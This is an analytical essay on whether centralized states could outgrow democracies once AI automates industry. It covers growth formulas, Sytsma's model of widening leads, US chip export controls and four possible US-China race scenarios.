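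Competition limits how far a country can go in that direction. Binder argues that companies and countries that own the machines would reinvest most of their output to keep up with each other. Forethought's summary of its interview with Binder adds that choosing slower growth is unstable under competition. Companies would feel this pressure at once, while voters would feel it only after a rival had visibly pulled ahead. If one country's industry doubled in a year and the other's in two, that would happen much faster than China built its lead over the past two decades.

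Businesses could also move. If one American state drives robots away with regulation, Binder writes, companies will build in a neighbouring state instead. Trammell calculates how quickly capital would shift if an investor had equal amounts in two countries, one raised its taxes, and all new investment went to the other. At a return of 5 percent a year, the second country would hold twice as much capital as the first after around a decade. At 100 percent, it would take a year. Robot factories need no local workforce, so they could be built in a desert or on the open sea.

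Investors in a democracy with strict rules could still get rich by building abroad, but this would do less for the country's power. A robot factory that an American company builds in the Gulf may pay dividends to Americans, but a foreign government decides whether it can make weapons, and could seize it. Differences in rules among American states do not have this drawback, and they may be the country's best protection against local vetoes.

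In a simple model in Binder's *Part 2*, a small investment in automated industry also grows quickly, but it doesn't catch up with a larger one. The economy takes about five years to double if it invests 13 percent of GDP in automated industry each year, and about twelve years if it invests 0.1 percent. The automated sector grows at the same rate in both cases, so the one that got 130 times as much investment stays 130 times as large.

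### What rulers do with the output

A ruler who takes output away from the public may not put it into machines. In the growth formula, palaces, police, prestige projects and weapons all count as consumption, because they don't add to productive capacity. Suppose a regime holds household consumption to 20 percent of output but spends 30 percent on its army, its security services and itself. It reinvests the remaining 50 percent, the same share as a democracy whose households consume half of output and which spends nothing on these.

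Binder warns that full automation could make every state a petrostate, with rulers who can ignore citizens whose taxes and work they do not need. Oil states have varied in how much they invest. Gulf monarchies built up large investment funds, while Venezuela's governments spent so much of the state oil company's income on other things that output fell from around 3 million barrels a day to well under 1 million. A ruler with a loyal robot army would face less pressure from citizens to spend on them, and less pressure to spend wisely. Fear of a foreign rival is probably a better safeguard against waste, but it would also increase military spending.

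### How much of the advantage is planning?

Compulsion and planning enter the formula in different places. Compulsion raises s, the share that goes into new capacity. Better planning reduces the waste, so that more of what a country invests turns into plant that works. If q is the useful share of investment, the formula becomes

g = q·s·(Y/K) − d

The next table uses the same invented losses as before. The planned economy wastes 30 percent, the market economy wastes 10 percent, and AI tools halve both, but here the waste applies only to investment. Machines have replaced workers in every row, with Y/K still at 0.8 and d at 0.1.

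| Economy | Reinvested | Useful share | Doubling time | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market, no AI planning tools | 50% | 90% | 32 months | 3.7-fold |
| Market, AI planning tools | 50% | 95% | 30 months | 4.1-fold |
| Centralized state, no AI planning tools | 70% | 70% | 28 months | 4.3-fold |
| Centralized state, AI planning tools | 70% | 85% | 22 months | 6.6-fold |
| Centralized state, AI planning tools, no forced saving | 50% | 85% | 35 months | 3.3-fold |

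Planning tools alone leave the centralized state behind the market, because it started with more waste. Forced saving alone puts it only slightly ahead, because so much of the extra investment is wasted. With both, it is about 60 percent larger than a market economy that also uses AI. The result depends on the invented numbers, and a state that initially wasted less would gain more from forced saving and less from AI. But the two gains multiply, so AI that cuts waste helps most where a government already forces investment through a wasteful system.

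Most of the difference still comes from AI replacing human workers. Without that, a state that raised its reinvestment rate from 50 to 70 percent would get a one-time gain and then return to its old growth rate. Good planning could delay that return but not prevent it.

A government could also force saving without planning the economy itself. Trammell notes that a state that owned all the capital need not plan centrally, because AI entrepreneurs could compete with one another, set prices and try new products while the profits went to the state. China is closer to this arrangement than to Gosplan. Its government can hold down consumption without taking on the harder job of telling every factory what to make. A democracy could also hold down consumption through taxes, as the United States did during the Second World War, but its voters would have to agree.

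## What would a planning advantage change in great-power competition?

If a country builds industry faster than its rival, it can also build weapons faster. Binder points out that American war planners paid for Leontief's input-output tables to learn how quickly factories could switch to making arms. Full automation would strengthen the link between industry and military power, because robots could build the weapons and operate many of them. A country with few people and many robot factories could then outgun a far more populous one.

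Head starts would also matter more than they do now. Binder calculates that if output doubles every year, a country that starts two years before its rival produces four times as much. At today's pace, with output doubling about every thirty years, the same head start gives a lead of about 5 percent. The fourfold lead would take some years to appear, though, because Binder estimates that the first doubling of energy output takes about four years. The leader would therefore have less than 40 percent more energy when its rival started.

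A smaller economy can make up part of the difference by spending more of its output on arms. A country with a quarter of its rival's output can build as many weapons if it spends 40 percent of output on them and the rival spends 10 percent. Both the United States and the Soviet Union passed 40 percent in the Second World War.

Nuclear weapons limit what an industrial lead can achieve. In 2025, Patel asked Erdil whether a country one year ahead in explosive growth could win a war outright, for example with swarms of mosquito-sized drones. Erdil doubted that the leading country would take the risk. Even the missiles that Russia had in the 1970s, or China in 1990, might be enough to deter an attack today.

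Erdil's argument applies better to a nuclear power's survival than to its interests abroad. The United States and Russia have not fought each other over Ukraine, but the number of shells that Russia and Ukraine can each get has still shaped the war. A very large lead in output might also weaken deterrence. If stopping a warhead cost three times as much as adding one, a country with the same output as its rival could not afford to stop them all, but a country with four times the output could. Nobody has shown that such a defence would work, and a few missed warheads would be a catastrophe, so Erdil is probably right about a lead of a year or two.

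### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A leader might become dominant without fighting anyone. Davidson considers this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a post that comes with a warning that it is speculative. If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson thinks that growth after AGI could be superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, because output can go into making more AI workers and robots. In the post's simplest model, a country's output is

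Y(t) = Y0/(1 − k·Y0·t)

where Y0 is its starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k·Y, so larger economies grow faster. The table sets k so that a country with an output of 100 starts by growing 5 percent a year.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 10 | 200 | 67 | 3 |
| 15 | 400 | 80 | 5 |
| 19 | 2,000 | 95 | 21 |

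The equation cannot hold for long, since it gives the larger country infinite output in year 20. It also assumes that each country grows in isolation. Countries that trade grow as a group, so if the United States kept its quarter of world output to itself, the countries producing the other three quarters could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to pull away.

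Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. China might pass half if it led in AI, especially if the most advanced AI required a massive industrial build-up, where a planning advantage would matter most.

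A leader that cut itself off from foreign supply chains would lose output, because no country can make advanced chips by itself. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output, and if output were doubling every year, it would recover quickly, so it might accept the loss or withdraw from trade gradually.

Davidson finds the objection that followers can copy harder to answer. The Chinese lab DeepSeek built its R1 model partly on training methods that American companies had developed, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to copy it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a leading country would have to stop its own companies from selling their best products abroad, and Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do that. It might be if it joined an alliance against authoritarian states,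 or if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and economy.

Davidson also expects most manufacturing after AGI to be outside the United States, because most factories and workers are elsewhere. For example, American AI might direct German workers in German factories to build robots. If several American AI companies competed for the business, the German firms could keep most of the profit. Robots made in Germany would then build the next generation there, so the location of today's factories would influence where later ones appeared.

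A centralized state may be better than a democracy at keeping technology to itself. In December 2023, for example, China banned the export of technology for making rare-earth magnets, although Chinese firms could have profited by selling it. Under Davidson's argument, centralization therefore has a second possible advantage, separate from running factories well.

A country that claimed most of the solar system during a temporary lead could stay ahead permanently, even after its rivals had copied its technology, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of the solar system's resources.

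### When does a lead feed on itself?

RAND's Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled when a lead in AGI fades and when it grows. The model follows the gaps between a leading and a trailing bloc. In simplified form, with x for the gap in the quality of their AI, z for the gap in how widely they use it, h for the gap in hardware and y for the gap in income per person, the equations are

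x′ = a·x + β·z

z′ = b·z + ρ·x − τ·(z − h)

h′ = c·h + μ·y

The dash means the change per year. When a, b and c are negative, leads shrink as the follower copies the leader's AI, adopts it and builds hardware. β measures how much the leader's AI improves through use, ρ how much improvements in AI widen its use, and μ how much extra income goes into hardware. The τ term applies only when the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run.

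With plenty of hardware and negative a and b, the lead grows if β·ρ is larger than a·b. Suppose a and b are both −0.2, so a·b is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, the product is 0.09 and even a small lead keeps growing. If a is positive, meaning better AI speeds up its own improvement, the lead grows in any case.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the unknown values at random and giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. The blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. That share of runs ranged from 39 to 62 percent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. At that income ratio, a leader that spent a tenth of its output on hardware would spend as much in one year as the follower produced in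 ten.

Those shares are poor evidence of how likely such dominance is. Sytsma drew values of *a* between −0.3 and 0.5, so about five runs in eight assumed AI that speeds up its own improvement. These runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps, and only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs produced one. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that it stays under control.

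Sytsma then tested what the trailing bloc could do once the leader's income was five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the trailing bloc restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and its ability to build more hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", it uses standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each strategy avoided a hundredfold gap by year 20.

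| | Medium denial | Strong denial | Strong containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up its own improvement | 6% | 12% | 1% |
| It does not | 68% | 93% | 19% |

In Sytsma's results, the trailing bloc usually gained more from acting earlier than from acting more forcefully. When AI sped up its own improvement, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the trailing bloc began early, and rarely if it waited. By contrast, the United States currently leads in AI and is using chip controls to restrict a follower. The results would apply to the United States if China pulled ahead.

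### Inventing a technology or spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that both governments worry too much about who invents the best AI. In a 2022 Stanford HAI interview, *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race*, he says that great powers have risen by spreading a general-purpose technology across many industries. In the late nineteenth century, Britain, France and Germany had more advanced science than the United States and built sophisticated machine tools, but American factories used machine tools more widely, to make interchangeable parts.

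Ding credits engineering education for much of this. The Morrill Act of 1862 supported a university in every state, and the number of universities grew from fewer than 20 to more than 100 within a few decades. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, while Germany's many engineers had weaker links to industry.

Ding's history can support either side of the argument about centralization. A state that sets targets for AI use in every industry, as China does through its AI Plus programme, seems to follow his advice about spreading the technology. But Ding warns that governments that set technical standards early often know too little and lock in methods that soon go out of date.

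Ding also expects AI to take about four decades to affect national productivity, as earlier technologies did. Binder disagrees, arguing that companies would bring in AGI workers much as they hire skilled people, without waiting for a new road network or electricity grid. People have adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. Binder's comparison is convincing for office work, but robots still need new factories, so they would probably spread more slowly.

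Sytsma's model could test Ding's idea, but its simulations never give one bloc better AI and the other wider use. The equations still give a simple rule for that case. If hardware is plentiful, both kinds of lead fade at the same rate, and β·ρ is large enough for somebody to pull away, the long-run winner depends on the sign of

√ρ·x + √β·z

With β at 0.4 and ρ at 0.1, a lead in use counts twice as much as an equal lead in quality. A bloc with AI about 50 percent better (x = 0.4) would eventually lose to one that used AI about 30 percent more widely (z = −0.25). Swapping β and ρ reverses the result. Which lead counts more therefore depends on whether companies' use of AI improves it more than improving it increases their use. Sytsma notes that no historical data exist for either value.

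Some Chinese researchers plan to train AI through robots that act in the physical world and learn from the results, according to Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Local governments have paid for "boot camps" where hundreds of robots practise tasks. Qian suggests that the shortage of chips partly explains the plan, which relies on China's strength in manufacturing and needs less computing than AI that improves its own code. In Qian's view, Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and cares more about practical uses such as replacing a shrinking workforce.

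### Chips and export controls

The shortage of advanced chips is the main limit on a centralized state that trails in AI. Such a state can pay rival teams to develop chips, as the Soviet Union did with rockets, and ration the chips it already has. But making advanced chips requires machines and materials from many countries, and Chinese planners cannot order a Dutch company to sell them the machine that prints the chips' smallest circuits.

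The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022 through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but it has since loosened some of the controls. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a general refusal to license Nvidia's H200 and similar chips for China with case-by-case review. According to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters must show that the total computing power they send to China will not exceed half of what they ship to American customers.

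In May, BIS closed a way around its chip export rules by confirming that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences too, wherever they are (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Chinese companies could still rent chips in data centres that other companies owned abroad. A new rule on this took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS (2026) said its purpose was to stop the use of remote computing to get around the limits on shipping chips.

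The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 750 H200 chips, and data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above that level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

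Chinese AI developers expect delays in releasing new models. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), sources say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all overseas computing. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports a delay to GLM-5.5, the next model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind competitors.

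These reports appeared within about a week of the rule taking effect, so they mostly record expectations. They also mix the effects of the chip controls with those of OpenAI and Anthropic blocking distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes pressure from the government and American labs at the same time. Nobody can yet tell how much of any delay comes from the chip controls. There is better evidence that controls slow the training of new models than that they slow factories, which can run on older models and need far less computing than training does.

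### Four possible races

What each side would want to do depends on who leads in AI and on whether centralization really speeds up industry.

| | Centralization speeds up industry | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies lead in AI | China starts late and catches up | Democracies stay ahead unless China copies them |
| China leads in AI | China starts first and grows faster | China starts first, and democracies can copy |

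If democracies lead and centralization speeds up industrial growth, the democracies' head start eventually runs out. In the earlier invented example, both economies used AI planning tools and the centralized state also forced saving. Suppose, as in that example, that the market economy doubles its industry every 30 months and the centralized state every 22. If the two start at the same size, a two-year head start lasts five and a half years after the centralized state begins, and a nine-month head start lasts about two. China already has about 1.6 times the manufacturing output of the United States, so at these growth rates it would overcome a two-year American head start in about nine months.

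China would then want to get capable AI by any route, put it into factories quickly and avoid war in the meantime. The United States would want to keep AI and chips out of Chinese hands and use its AI lead to build factories while that lead lasted. A leader that expects its rival to overtake it has a reason to act while it is still ahead, perhaps by making threats or cutting off trade. The rival, expecting this, has a reason to build more nuclear weapons.

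If democracies lead and centralization does not help, China gains nothing by waiting. It would want access to foreign AI or a limit on how fast the leading country grows. Without either, it would rely more on spying and nuclear weapons. The United States would have less reason to hurry and could offer access to AI in return for limits on its military use.

If China leads in AI and centralization also speeds up its industry, the democracies would face the worst combination. They would want to pool their production at once and restrict exports of any machinery China still has to import. They would also want an agreement to slow down, but China would have little reason to sign one. China's shortage of chips makes this case unlikely for now.

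If China leads in AI but gains nothing from centralization, the democracies would do best to copy China's technology. Many Chinese labs release models that anyone can download, and private investors elsewhere could use them. Beijing would then have a reason to stop the releases and restrict robot sales, and its control over companies would help it do so.

### What democracies could do

Allied production would change the calculation most. The United States, Japan, Germany and South Korea together have about $5 trillion in manufacturing output, slightly more than China. If all four started two years before China, at the same invented growth rates, China would need about six years to catch up, compared with nine months against the United States alone. But the United States would have to share its AI with the other three, and all four would have to accept one another's products. American governments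 have often put tariffs on allied goods instead.

Faster permitting would help in all four cases, because construction delays would slow any industrial build-up in its early years. Governments could approve standard designs in advance and set deadlines for objections, so that disputes end before construction starts. This would take some power from residents, but far less than forced saving would.

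Emergency planning powers have a good record when most people accept the goal, as in 1943. Governments could prepare these powers without using them by collecting data on suppliers of scarce parts, testing software that allots those parts, and paying factories to keep spare capacity. The failure at the Mesquite shell plant suggests that officials using such powers should still have to test the equipment they buy.

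Export controls on robots look weaker than export controls on chips. Chinese factories still buy nearly half their new robots from foreign makers, so an export ban would hurt at first. But several of those makers build robots in China, and Chinese makers already supply the rest. Chip controls have had more effect because few companies can make the most advanced chips. A ban on importing Chinese robots would keep democracies from relying on a rival, but it would also make their own factories more expensive to build.

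An agreement on pace would be easier to check for factories than for software, since power stations and steelworks are visible in satellite images. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships, which were also hard to hide. The limits held for more than a decade, until Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Binder doubts that countries could stop an industrial explosion by agreement, because every country would have to join and each would be tempted to cheat. Limits on particular weapons, such as armed robots, would require less of each country. Both sides are most likely to accept such limits while neither knows who would win.

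That uncertainty could also push democracies to centralize without good reason. Americans have overestimated planned economies before. In 1961 Paul Samuelson's best-selling economics textbook projected that Soviet output might overtake American output as early as 1984, and the 1980 edition moved the earliest date to 2002. During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead.

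A democracy that centralized in response to a false alarm would give up much of the competition and experiment that make it productive. It would also increase the danger Davidson describes, since a small group could more easily seize an economy already directed by one office. But Sytsma's simulations suggest that waiting for certainty also does harm. Governments can ease this tradeoff by acting early on permitting and allied production, which are useful even if centralization gives no advantage. They can hold back the power to direct the whole economy until electricity use, freight and construction times show a rival pulling ahead, and write an expiry date into the law that grants it.
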